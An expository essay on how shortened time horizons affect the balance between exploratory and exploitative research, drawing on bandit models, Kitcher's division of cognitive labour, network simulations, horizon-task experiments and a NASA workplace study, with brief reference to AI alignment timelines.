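# How deadline pressure shifts science from exploration toward exploitation

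## Exploration, exploitation and the kinds of deadline science works under

Research divides roughly into exploration, which pursues lines of work whose value is unknown and which may yield nothing, and exploitation, which extends or applies methods already known to work. Every laboratory, funding agency and scientist has to split time and money between the two. People commonly expect researchers with little time left to drop uncertain new lines and push harder on the methods they already have. The question comes up in war, in epidemics and, more recently, among AI safety researchers who expect very powerful systems soon.

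### March's distinction

The standard source for the two terms is *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991), by James March, an organisation theorist at Stanford. March listed examples instead of giving a strict definition. Exploration includes search, variation, risk taking, experimentation, play, flexibility, discovery and innovation. Exploitation includes refinement, choice, production, efficiency, selection, implementation and execution. He was writing about firms and other organisations, and some of the items fit a laboratory only loosely. The distinction that applies to science is whether anyone yet knows that a line of work produces results.

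March's explanation of why exploitation tends to win does not depend on any deadline. Returns from exploration are "systematically less certain, more remote in time" than those from exploitation. A researcher who refines a familiar method soon learns whether the refinement helped. Each success makes the researcher better at the method and so more likely to succeed with it again, and this growing competence can keep the researcher from adopting a better method. A decline in exploratory work during a rush is therefore little evidence that the deadline caused it, unless the work is compared with science done without such pressure.

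He also built a small simulation of how quick agreement can limit what an organisation learns. Fifty individuals hold beliefs about thirty yes-or-no facts, which nobody observes directly, and their organisation keeps a shared code of accepted beliefs. In each period, individuals who differ from the code adopt its beliefs with a fixed probability, while the code shifts toward the majority view among individuals whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. Eventually everyone agrees, rightly or wrongly, and learning stops. When individuals adopted the code quickly, they agreed sooner but ended up knowing less, because the code can improve only by drawing on people who still disagree with it. Final knowledge was highest when the code changed quickly and individuals changed slowly. Individuals have no obvious private reason to learn slowly, though, since in the simulation fast learners gained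 from the presence of slow learners, while slow learners did not gain from the presence of fast ones.

A 1980 grant application illustrates the choice between exploration and exploitation. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) describe how Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Two built on his past research. The third was gene targeting in mammalian cells, which requires newly introduced DNA to find its matching sequence in the cell's genome. The reviewers liked the two safe projects but thought a match was extremely unlikely. The NIH awarded the grant but advised Capecchi to drop the gene targeting, and he put almost all his effort into it anyway. Within four years he had strong evidence that it could work, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the techniques behind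 knockout mice. By March's distinction, the safe projects were exploitation and the gene targeting was exploration, and it would have been exploration even if it had failed. People tell the story because the gamble succeeded, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that it may be atypical, since a scientist who responds to incentives would probably have taken the advice.

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. People in the field often discuss their timelines, which are their estimates of when AI will reach some stated, very high level of capability, because they want working methods before then. Exploration in alignment includes agent foundations, which seeks a mathematical theory of goal-directed agents and might take human researchers decades to make practical. Exploitation includes fitting an existing monitoring technique to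 the next model. Research on the same subject can be either kind. For example, searching for a wholly new way to read a network's internal workings is exploration, even though some existing ways already have uses. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) disputes the worry that short timelines leave some lines of alignment research no time to matter. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, rates detailed plans built on "shovel-ready techniques" as most valuable if timelines are short. It adds that some of the work suited to long timelines loses value if people put it off.

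### Why science needs both

An organisation that only explores, March argued, pays for experiments and never develops what they turn up. One that only exploits gets stuck with a method that is stable and second-rate. The best evidence that individual scientists need both comes from a study of hot streaks, which are bursts of high-impact work close together in a career. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, traced 20,040 scientists, along with artists and film directors. They sorted each scientist's papers into topics according to shared references, and then measured how evenly the papers were spread over the topics:

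H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i, and n is the number of papers in the period. The score is 0 if all of a scientist's papers are on one topic and 1 if each is on a different topic.

Scientists worked on a wider spread of topics before a hot streak, and a narrower one during it, than in randomised careers where the streak began at an arbitrary moment. The topic spread of John Fenn, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry in 2002, fell from 0.55 to 0.25 as he settled on electrospray ionization. Focus without earlier exploration coincided with the start of a hot streak less often than chance would predict, as did exploration without later focus. Exploration followed by exploitation was the only combination that exceeded the baseline, by 19.2% for scientists.

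Liu and colleagues also found that the topic scientists went on to exploit was less likely than the others they had tried to be the latest, the most cited or the most popular. Anyone forced to choose early, and choosing by citations, would often have picked the wrong topic. In the same study, scientists worked in smaller teams before a hot streak and in larger ones during it. These findings are correlations, and the causation may partly run the other way, because people who stumble on something good naturally drop their other topics. Still, the findings are a reason not to treat every shift to exploitation as damage, since successful careers show the same shift as they take off. Scientists who have not yet found anything worth exploiting have the most to lose from a deadline.

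The benefit of exploration also depends on what the rest of the field is doing. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning after 2013. Those who stayed with their old topics published more but had less impact. Changing topics also has drawbacks, including career risk and the time needed to retool, which is harder to spare when a researcher has little time.

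### Five kinds of deadline

Deadlines shorten the horizon, the time left to use a result, but they can do so in quite different ways.

A fixed deadline is known in advance, and nothing a researcher achieves will change it. The Pew Scholarship, for example, was a one-time grant for early-career life scientists that paid $60,000 a year for four years, according to Azoulay and colleagues. A researcher who knows the end date can plan backwards from it, trying several things at first and settling on the best later.

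Under a recurring review, scientists with good results get more time. Capecchi worked under one, since the most common NIH grant for projects that scientists propose themselves typically runs three to five years before it comes up for renewal. Reviewers judge the results available at the time, so a three-year review can discourage a ten-year line of work even when the research has no other deadline.

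In a priority race, teams compete to publish the same result first, and each team's deadline is the unknown date on which a rival will publish. The loser forfeits the credit, but science gets the result either way. March gave a reason to expect more risk-taking in such races. He imagined competitors whose performances are random draws from a bell curve, with the prize going to the best. Against one opponent, only a higher average improves the chance of winning. As the number of opponents grows, variability matters more, and in the limit the average stops mattering. A long shot can therefore be the sensible choice in a crowded contest. But March's calculation leaves out how long each performance takes, so a scientist cannot use it to decide whether to try a long shot that is also slow.

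An emergency has no cut-off date after which a solution is useless. A late treatment for an epidemic disease still saves people who have not yet caught it. But losses mount every week until the problem is solved, which favours methods that are already available. If those methods plainly fail, refining them saves nobody, and the same urgency becomes a reason to try something new.

An AI timeline is a forecast date, and nobody knows whether it is right. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues against planning around any single year; his own 80% range for the arrival of transformative AI ran from 3 to 100 years. He gives the example of writing a book, which he reckons needs about five years to have real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book has roughly a four in five chance of having that impact in time.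 Someone who treated the early end of the range as a fixed date would never start it. Much foundational research, PhDs and the founding of new fields also take time, and most of this work would look worse than quicker options if only the next three years counted. Ord thinks there may be a risk that people working on the AI transition are betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it.

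Unlike the other deadlines, a forecast can also differ between two colleagues in the same office, and either can revise theirs overnight.

### Speed, reliability, novelty and breadth

Arguments about whether deadlines help or harm science often fail to distinguish between four outcomes. Speed is how soon a usable result appears. Reliability is whether the result holds up when others check it. Novelty is how far work departs from what its author, or anyone, has done before. Breadth is how many lines of research a field pursues at once. Novelty and breadth are the easiest to confuse. If fifty laboratories leave their separate subjects for the same new one, each is doing work that is new to it, but the field has become narrower.

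Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to identify the papers that relied on AI methods among 41.3 million in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times the citations. But a batch of AI-assisted papers typically covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than a batch of other papers, apparently because AI users concentrate where data are plentiful. Output per person is a rough measure of speed, and Hao and colleagues say that they cannot fully establish cause. They also acknowledge that crowding may help replication, in which case the same change could make a field narrower but more reliable.

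### How researchers measure exploration

Some measures use keywords. Azoulay and colleagues took the subject terms that the US National Library of Medicine attaches to biomedical papers and calculated the average age of each scientist's terms, counting from the first year a term appeared anywhere in the library's index. They also measured how much a scientist's terms overlapped between an earlier and a later period, and how concentrated they were on a few subjects. When new keywords are used to measure novelty, a laboratory that takes up last year's popular technique scores as novel, although other people have already shown that the technique works. And because the terms come from a controlled list, a new idea has no term of its own until the library adds one.

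Other researchers measure distance from a scientist's earlier work, but the result depends heavily on how finely they divide topics. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) uses the subject codes of physics papers. When it uses all six digits of the code, most papers count as exploratory and many scientists seem to explore all the time. A much-discussed finding also relies on distance: a paper's impact falls the further its author has pivoted, or moved away from the subject of earlier work. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer questioned the use of journals rather than fields as the unit of analysis and thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. A more basic problem is that distance from earlier work is not the same as exploration. A scientist can move to a distant subject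 and apply its textbook methods without exploring much, or can explore by trying an untested method on an old subject.

The hot-streak study measured the spread of topics within single careers, and Hao and colleagues measured it across whole fields. Results from this measure can reverse depending on the level at which it is applied. AI-assisted papers as a body covered less ground than conventional papers, but a single AI-assisted paper together with everything that cited it covered 3.46% more than its conventional counterpart. The measure has a different weakness for individuals, since someone who spends ten years on one unproven idea scores as a pure exploiter.

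All these measures also rely on published papers, and exploration that finds nothing often goes unpublished. Azoulay and colleagues partly addressed this by counting flops, papers that did worse on citations than anything the scientist had published before, but this still leaves out unpublished failures. If a deadline makes people less willing to write up failures, the measures will show less exploration even if people explored as much as before.

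### The claim under test

The testable claim is that researchers whose time horizon shortens give a smaller share of their effort to exploration than comparable researchers whose horizon stays the same. It has some theoretical support from bandit problems, which are mathematical models of repeated choice between options whose payoffs can be learned only by trying them. The claim would be weakened if the two groups did not differ, or if exploration rose under pressure, which could happen in a crowded race or in an emergency where nothing yet works.

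A claim that the shift does harm needs separate evidence on a specific outcome, because research may lose breadth but gain speed. Comparisons of research under different levels of deadline pressure also have to hold other factors constant. This is difficult with crash programmes, the large, urgent research efforts that governments aim at a specific problem, because they usually combine urgency with money, staff and a chosen target.

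## What mathematical models predict when time is short

In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", a gambler repeatedly chooses between machines with unknown payout rates. Playing the machine with the best record so far is exploitation, and trying another is exploration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes scientists in the same position when they compare a new treatment with an existing one and have to decide when to stop testing and use whichever looks better. Trying an unfamiliar option may bring an immediate reward, and it also provides information that can improve later choices. That information is worth more when more choices remain. On the last play it is worth nothing, so the gambler should pick the machine with the highest expected payout.

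### How the end date enters a bandit problem

In 1974 Gittins and Jones discovered a convenient way to solve many bandit problems: calculate a score for each option separately, and always choose the option with the highest score. Their theory requires an infinite horizon, as *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) explains. With a limited number of plays, the score also has to depend on how many are left, which adds a dimension to the calculation. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a definition for payoffs that vary around an unknown average μ:

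γ(ν, σ², m) = max { γ : sup E[(μ − γ)τ] ≥ 0 }, with 1 ≤ τ ≤ m

Here ν and σ² are the mean and variance of the gambler's current beliefs about μ, and m is the number of plays left. The gambler plays τ times, deciding after each result whether to stop, and "sup" means that the gambler uses the best possible stopping rule. The score γ is the highest price per play that the gambler could pay for the machine without expecting to lose money.

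With one play left, τ must be 1 and the score equals the expected payoff, ν. Each extra play allows more ways of stopping, so a longer horizon can raise the score but never lower it. The difference between the score and ν is in effect a bonus for uncertainty, and it disappears as the end approaches. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) defines a similar finite-horizon score from the current beliefs about an option and the time remaining.

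### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has a known method that yields 1 unit of useful results a year. A new line of work takes s years to test and yields nothing during that time. It then has a 0.2 probability of yielding 3 units a year. Otherwise it is worthless, and the researcher goes back to the known method. Results produced after T years are useless.

A researcher who never tests the new line produces T units. One who tests it can expect 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 units a year afterwards, for the T − s years that remain. Testing is the better choice if

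1.4(T − s) > T, which means T > 3.5s

If the test takes two years, it is worth running only when the researcher has more than seven years left. The researcher loses two units of output during the test. Afterward, the answer adds 0.4 units a year on average (a one-in-five chance of two extra units), so making up the loss takes another five years. The new line is as promising with six years left as with twenty, but six years is too short to make up the loss.

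The researcher should also test at once or not at all, because a later test uses up the same two units but leaves fewer years to benefit. If someone with ten years left waits four years, the test is no longer worth doing.

The quality of the known method matters as much as the deadline. Testing breaks even when the known method yields 3(T − s)/(T + 4s) units a year, which is this example's version of the Gittins score. For a two-year test:

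| Years left | Test if the known method yields less than |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 units a year |
| 7 | 1 unit a year |
| 12 | 1.5 units a year |
| 22 | 2 units a year |

If the known method yields nothing, as in an epidemic without a treatment, the test sacrifices no output and is worthwhile whenever more than two years remain. Because the threshold is a multiple of s, deadlines discourage slow exploration most. A six-month test of the same idea would be worthwhile with just over 21 months left.

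### When the end date is random

Now suppose that nobody knows the end date, and that the chance of the end arriving is the same in every year that begins. Let M be the average time left. The test finishes in time with probability e^(−s/M). If it does, the researcher can again expect M more years, since under a constant hazard the past has no bearing on how long the future will last. Testing is then worth 1.4M × e^(−s/M), against M for the known method, and it is the better choice if

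1.4e^(−s/M) > 1, which means M > s / ln 1.4 ≈ 2.97s

A two-year test is worthwhile if the researcher has at least seven years before a fixed deadline, but an average of about 5.9 years is enough if the end date is uncertain. Uncertainty lowers the threshold because the researcher loses at most the two units given up for the test if the end comes early, while each additional year before a late end adds 0.4 units to the expected gain, without limit.

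A researcher at this threshold will usually end up worse off for running the test. There is a 29% chance that the end comes before the test is over, and the researcher gains only if the line of research works and the end comes after year three, which happens about 12% of the time. The median time left is 4.1 years, but someone who treated that as a fixed deadline would reject a test that is worth running, much as Ord's would-be author would never start the book.

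Uncertainty about the deadline does not always favor exploring. If the end could come anywhere between five and nine years from now, the test is sure to finish and the gain rises steadily with the time left, so only the average time left matters. The threshold is again seven years. Uncertainty favors exploring only if some chance of a very early end is balanced by some chance of a very late one.

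### When colleagues can use the result

Suppose that one of ten researchers runs the test while the other nine carry on with the known method, and that all ten can adopt the new line if it works. During the test the group produces 9s units, and afterwards an expected 14 units a year. The test is worthwhile for the group if

9s + 14(T − s) > 10T, which means T > 1.25s

A group of ten researchers needs at least 2.5 years left to justify a two-year test. The group still gives up two units to run the test, but the answer is now worth four units a year, which makes up for the loss in six months. For a group of n, the threshold is s(1 + 2.5/n), where s is the length of the test in years. The threshold approaches s as the group grows but never falls below it, because a result that arrives after a fixed deadline helps nobody. If the end date is random, ten researchers need an average of only about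 1.2 years, because even a one-in-five chance of finishing the two-year test in time is enough to justify it.

These figures assume that colleagues believe the result and can switch without loss. They also don't show who would run the test. A researcher who cares only about their own output still needs seven years left for the test to be worthwhile, so with between 2.5 and seven years left, the group would gain from a test that no member has a reason to run. With more than seven years, each would still prefer a colleague to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kummerfeld and Zollman found in simulations that scientists who explored only as much as suited them individually left exploration to others, and the community explored too little. A funder could change this incentive by rewarding people whose tests fail, an idea close to Manso's model of incentives for innovation.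 A group that stops exploring as a deadline approaches may therefore be responding sensibly to the time left, or it may have failed to share the burden of a test that was still worth running.

### Thinking and doing under a deadline

Many people who work to a deadline have a plausible first idea that may turn out to be fundamentally wrong, rather than a method that steadily produces results. *On Risk and Time Pressure* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) models someone in this position who needs one solution by a fixed date. Its main example is an entrepreneur who has to reach a milestone before the money runs out.

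At every moment the person divides their effort between "doing", or trying to make the first idea work, and "thinking", or looking for an alternative. The first idea is good with probability p. If it is good, doing produces a solution at an average rate λ, and if it is bad, doing never produces one. Thinking is less risky because it produces progress at a known rate μ, but turning that progress into a solution takes more time. The value of progress therefore shrinks as the deadline approaches and reaches zero at the deadline. Effort reduces the person's payoff, but the reward for a solution is high enough that they never give up early. Thinking is clearly exploration, but doing is only loosely exploitation, because nobody yet knows whether the first idea works.

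Without a deadline, a sufficiently optimistic person starts by doing, because success would save effort. As failures accumulate, they lose confidence in the idea and eventually switch permanently to thinking. With a deadline, if effort is free and a solution is worth the same by either route, thinking instead comes first, while there is still time to turn progress into a solution, and doing comes last. Carnehl and Schneider call this final period a "Hail Mary", after the desperate long pass at the end of an American football game.

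When there is a deadline and effort is a burden, the best plan can be doing, then thinking, then doing again. The person returns to an idea they had set aside, even though they have learned nothing new in its favour, because too little time is left for more thinking to be worthwhile. Under the model's main assumptions, a second period of thinking is never worthwhile, because the value of progress keeps falling whatever the person does. With less time, the best plan skips the first period of doing and starts with thinking, and with very little time it consists only of doing.

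Carnehl and Schneider illustrate the model with a first idea that is 75% likely to be good, a λ of 0.75, and both progress and its conversion taking one unit of time on average. A solution is worth 5, and effort costs 0.5 per unit of time. Solving their equations for three deadlines gives the following plans, each of which stops as soon as either approach succeeds:

| Deadline | Best plan | Chance of a solution | Chance of a solution through thinking |
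|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doing throughout | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | Thinking for 2.80, then doing for 1.20 | 91% | 89% |
| 6 | Doing for 0.27, thinking for 4.68, then doing for 1.05 | 98% | 84% |

Cutting the deadline from 6 to 4 units of time moves thinking to the start of the plan and makes it more likely to produce the solution, because the person no longer has time to gamble briefly on a quick success. Carnehl and Schneider suggest that an investor who wants early research into alternatives might therefore set a deadline shorter than the investor's own. The deadline has to be intermediate, because one that is too short leads straight to the Hail Mary. Cutting the deadline from 6 to 4 also lowers the overall chance of success from 98% to 91% and reduces the time set aside for thinking from 4.68 to 2.80.

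Carnehl and Schneider call the short initial gamble in the last row a false start. They prove that, in a version of the model where progress leads to a dependable new method, anyone following a three-stage plan would be more likely to succeed if they moved all the doing to the end. People make false starts anyway because an early success saves effort. The founder of the start-up Triangulate, for instance, admitted after it failed that he had rushed to launch its platform when he should have researched the market first. In the illustration above, though, moving the doing to the end would raise the chance of success by less than half a percentage point. Greater confidence in the first idea can also lower the chance of finding any solution in time, because people may spend longer on that idea.

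The model and the worked example lead to different advice because they make different assumptions about the current method. In the worked example the known method is steady, so there is no reason to delay a worthwhile test, and a shorter deadline can only cancel the exploration. When the current method is itself a gamble, as in the model, a shorter deadline can also change the order of work. Carnehl and Schneider add that their three-stage pattern still holds if the deadline is random, provided that it becomes more likely to arrive as time passes. They also suggest testing the model on tenure clocks. In fields where thinking and conversion are fast enough, researchers with clocks of intermediate length should take longer on average to meet the tenure requirements than those with shorter or longer clocks.

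### Dividing a community between methods

Unlike a single researcher, a scientific community can try several approaches at once. The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to discover the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which everyone agrees is more promising, or guess at the structure using tinker-toy models. If every chemist chooses crystallography and it happens to be the wrong method, the community never finds the answer.

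In Kitcher's simplest version, n researchers working on a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to additional workers. He assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. With N researchers in total, the best number to put on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

and dividing the community pays if ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN. Take ten researchers, a favourite with p₁ = 0.6 and a rival with p₂ = 0.2. If k is 0.5, six should work on the favourite and four on the rival, which gives a 74% chance of success, compared with 60% if all ten choose the favourite. If k is 0.1, all ten should choose the favourite.

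Time does not affect this division, because Kitcher assumed that the methods' chances stay in the same ratio over any interval. Suppose instead that k grows by 0.05 with each year available, so that k is 0.5 with ten years and 0.1 with two. Dividing the community then helps only if it has more than 2.2 years, or about 2.4 because the number of researchers on each method must be whole. The condition depends on time multiplied by the number of researchers, so a community of fifty would need less than six months. As in the worked example, exploring remains worthwhile much closer to a deadline for a large group than for a small one. The economist Richard Nelson made a related case for parallel approaches, in which a project pursues several solutions to one problem at once.

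In Kitcher's second version, a method may achieve little until enough people work on it. A shorter deadline would presumably raise the number needed, and if a single method needs the whole community, everyone should work on the most promising one. When a community has to choose between two theories of nearly equal merit, Kitcher again usually favours dividing the work, but he explicitly makes an exception for cases where immediate action is worth far more than settling the dispute.

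Kitcher's best-known result concerns selfish scientists. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being the winner. Crowding then makes a method less attractive, so some people leave it for the rival. In the ten-year case above, the group would settle at nine and one, which gives a 67% chance of success. That is better than having all ten on one method but worse than the best possible split. With less than about 6.9 years, the prize would no longer lead anyone to switch. A researcher who leaves the favourite gives up a one-in-ten share of its chance of success, even though the other nine can do most of the work without them. Between roughly 2.4 and 6.9 years, the community needs someone to try the rival method, but no prize-seeker would. Kitcher's remedy for a similar problem was a laboratory head who can move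 a whole team at once.

Michael Strevens developed the argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), defending the priority rule, which gives the credit to the first discoverer, as a way of distributing resources among research programmes for the benefit of society. Later work has cast doubt on this defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Muldoon and Weisberg found that scientists no longer divide themselves well among projects if they know little about what others are doing or how likely each project is to succeed. This is a serious limitation in an emergency, when people start new projects quickly and few have had time to publish. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that the defence assumes findings will replicate, even though the priority rule itself discourages replication. In another simulation described in the encyclopedia, by Tiokhin,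 Yan and Morgan, the rule leads a community to use smaller samples and produce less reliable findings. The priority rule may therefore spread researchers over more approaches while making each result less trustworthy. Hill and Stein's race model addresses that loss of quality directly.

### Mavericks and followers

In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists who, unlike Kitcher's, have to discover the odds rather than knowing them before they choose. Their landscape is a grid of 10,201 possible approaches to a topic. Height represents the importance of what an approach would reveal, and there are two peaks. "Controls" climb towards higher ground and ignore everyone else, "followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid those approaches.

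Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, after an average of 6,075 rounds. Ten mavericks found both in 99% of runs, after an average of 80 rounds. Ten followers never found both. If a round is a day's research, as Weisberg and Muldoon suggest for illustration, the mavericks took less than three months and the controls more than sixteen years. Based on these results, a community short on time should include as many mavericks as possible.

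The model leaves out most of what makes it difficult to work to a deadline. Research uses no resources, and an untried approach takes no longer to investigate than a familiar one. Weisberg and Muldoon acknowledged that real mavericks probably need more resources, since they cannot borrow other people's techniques and equipment, and they warned against drawing quantitative conclusions. In 2015, Alexander and colleagues also reported a coding error in the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes corrected and modified versions that support a weaker claim. In Pöyhönen's version, mixed groups can outperform pure groups of mavericks if maverick research takes slightly longer, and diversity helps only on difficult landscapes. In Thoma's version, diversity helps if scientists can change approach easily and know what others are doing. Changing approach is hard in a short time, so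 a deadline could remove the flexibility that this benefit depends on.

### Communication and early agreement

Communities can also lose variety by sharing results too widely. Zollman (2007) used a bandit model in which scientists choose between an established treatment, known to succeed half the time, and a new one that is very slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever treatment currently looks superior and sees the results of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone is connected to everyone, a run of bad results can turn the whole community against the new treatment. Nobody then collects more data on it, so the mistake becomes permanent. In a sparser network, fewer people see the bad results, and some keep using the new treatment long enough to show that it is better. Zollman concluded that communities face a trade-off between reliability and speed in reaching the right answer.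 March's simulation of quick agreement showed much the same trade-off.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a much wider range of settings, running each at least 10,000 times. Sparse communication improved accuracy only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and almost no difference between the treatments. On easier problems it slowed learning and had no particular benefit. In Zollman's original set-up, the success rates were 50% and 50.1%, so a community that settled on the wrong treatment would have one fewer success per thousand patients. That could matter a great deal over decades, but in an emergency it is a small loss to accept for a quick decision.

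The scientists in these simulations always choose what looks best at the moment and don't plan around an end date, so a deadline doesn't change their choices and can only cut the process short. A sparse network that would eventually have reached the right answer may then still be divided. Withholding results is only one way to preserve variety on hard problems. In other simulations that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, fully connected communities did better than sparse ones if their members occasionally learned about the option they were not using, or hesitated before abandoning their current theory. Scientists working to a deadline could keep sharing everything and ask a few groups to persist with the less popular option.

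*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* proposes that many mechanisms that help groups solve problems do so by keeping several solutions under consideration while the group is still deciding. But the diversity has to be temporary. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the same mechanisms do harm when they stop a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. When there is a deadline, each month of disagreement leaves one month less to use the theory the community finally chooses.

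## Laboratory experiments and workplace studies of time pressure

Models show how a rational gambler should respond as the end of a game approaches. Real people may misjudge the value of information, or be too hurried to think about it. Psychologists test this by controlling how much time people have in simple gambling games. Evidence about working scientists is harder to interpret, because employers don't assign urgent work at random.

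### Fewer choices left

The standard experiment is the horizon task, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). Participants play many short games, each with two slot machines that pay varying amounts around an unknown average. The experimenters dictate the first four plays of each game, and the participant then has either one free choice or six.

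The dictated plays control what a participant knows. In some games, participants see one result from one machine and three from the other, so the machine with one result offers more information. If they choose it more often with six choices left than with one, the difference measures directed exploration, a deliberate search for information. In other games, they see two results from each machine. If they pick the machine with the worse record more often with six choices left than with one, the difference measures random exploration, in which people choose less consistently and find new information by chance. The two seem to have partly separate causes. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected only the directed kind.

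Wilson and colleagues found more random and directed exploration when people had six choices left than in shorter games. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out that a general liking for unfamiliar options cannot explain the difference, because the same people play games of both lengths. The result agrees with the theory of finite horizons.

### Less time for each choice

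Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, instead varied the time available for each decision. In their experiment, 99 people played 40 rounds of a game with four options online. They had unlimited time for each choice in half the rounds and 400 milliseconds in the other half, where they earned nothing if they were late. Every round had 20 choices, so learning about the options was potentially as useful in the hurried rounds as in the others.

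Under time pressure, people spread their choices less widely and earned less. The odds that they would repeat their previous choice were 1.4 times as high. To find out why, Wu and colleagues estimated how much value participants placed on each option:

Q = α(m + β√v) + γδ

Here m is the reward a participant should expect from the option given the results so far, and √v is the uncertainty about it. The term δ is 1 for the option chosen last time and 0 for the others. Under time pressure, the bonus for uncertainty, β, fell from 0.26 to 0.16, while the tendency to repeat the previous choice, γ, rose from 1.58 to 1.91. With unlimited time, people tended to seek out uncertain options around the third choice of a round and do so less afterwards. This early exploration almost disappeared when they had to hurry.

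The remaining term, α, measures how closely people's choices followed the estimated values. It fell from 9.21 to 7.31, which is usually interpreted as more random exploration. But hurried participants were often repeating poor options, not sampling a wider range, so a measure of randomness alone would have been misleading.

Having few choices left is therefore a different pressure from having little time for each choice. When few choices remain, information is less valuable, and exploring less is the right response. A tight limit on each decision leaves the information as valuable as before but makes it harder to work out where to look. Wu and colleagues found that people took longer over uncertain options, and regard the shift to repetition as a sensible way to save mental effort, even though participants earned fewer rewards as a result. A scientist with a permanent post and a full diary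 might explore more with fewer meetings, but a few free afternoons would not make a slow new line of research worth starting for a scientist whose project ends next year.

Earlier experiments on time pressure produced conflicting results. According to Wu and colleagues, some found that time pressure made people and monkeys more drawn to uncertain options. In one experiment, people under time pressure preferred a known payoff when they stood to gain and an uncertain one when they stood to lose. Wu and colleagues tested only gains. If the pattern for losses holds outside the laboratory, time pressure could lead researchers to gamble in an emergency.

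### From minutes to years

Participants in the experiment on hurried choices spent about 13 minutes on the task. In *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism for reduced random exploration in older adults* (2025), people took 30 to 45 minutes to play 144 games of the horizon task. Trying an option in these games takes one choice, and the result appears immediately. Participants do not have to invent the options, learn a new technique or justify a failed attempt to a funder.

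The horizon task can still be informative about longer periods if time is measured in tests. Players have either one choice left or six, and trying a machine takes one choice. For a line of research that takes two years to test, the equivalent horizons are two years and twelve. In the worked example of a two-year test, a researcher working alone needed more than seven years for the test to be worthwhile, so the experiment compares a horizon that is clearly too short with one that is comfortably long. It shows that people notice the difference, but not what they would do with six or eight years left, when the decision is hard. Asking scientists how they would use grants of different lengths comes closer to that decision, although the grants are hypothetical.

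### Five years in a NASA laboratory

The best-known long-term study of scientists under time pressure, Andrews and Farris's *Time Pressure and Performance of Scientists and Engineers* (1972), found that pressure was associated with better work. It surveyed scientists and engineers in a NASA research division that studied how extreme physical conditions affect materials. There were 117 respondents in 1965 and 118 five years later, including 78 from the first survey. Each person reported how much of a typical month they spent at each of five levels of pressure, from completely relaxed to behind on important deadlines.

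Colleagues who knew the participants' work, about two-thirds of them supervisors, ranked their performance over the previous five years. "Innovation" meant adding to knowledge through new and useful lines of research, which is close to successful exploration. "Productiveness" meant adding to it along established lines, which is close to exploitation. "Usefulness" meant helping the organisation carry out its responsibilities. Andrews and Farris adjusted all the scores for training and experience.

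People who reported more pressure in 1965 tended to score higher on innovation, productiveness and usefulness over the next five years. The correlation with usefulness was 0.49. People who had spent at least half their time relaxed averaged the 34th percentile for later usefulness, while those who had spent at least half under great pressure averaged the 74th. The second group included only about nine people, or 8% of those surveyed in 1965. Almost everyone wanted some pressure, but innovation and productiveness were low among people who had far more than they wanted.

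These findings are evidence against the idea that urgency simply drives out new ideas. They are weaker evidence about the balance between exploration and exploitation, because the judges' scores for the three qualities correlated at 0.7 to 0.8. Someone who ranked high for innovation usually ranked high for productiveness too, so the scores would hardly have shown a shift of effort from new lines of work to established ones. The survey also asked about urgency in an ordinary month, and an engineer with several urgent requests may still expect to work in the same laboratory for decades.

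### Whether able people attract urgent work

Managers may give urgent jobs to the people they trust most. Ability would then explain both the pressure and the performance. Andrews and Farris cite some evidence for this from two 1971 studies, one by Farris and one by Swain. In both, scientists felt more time pressure if more of their colleagues named them as helpful with technical problems.

Andrews and Farris checked whether good work also attracted pressure. If it did, people's usefulness up to 1965 should have predicted the pressure they were under in 1970, but the correlation was only 0.10. The overall pattern also held among people who were not supervisors in either year. Andrews and Farris concluded that pressure may have been partly responsible for the better performance.

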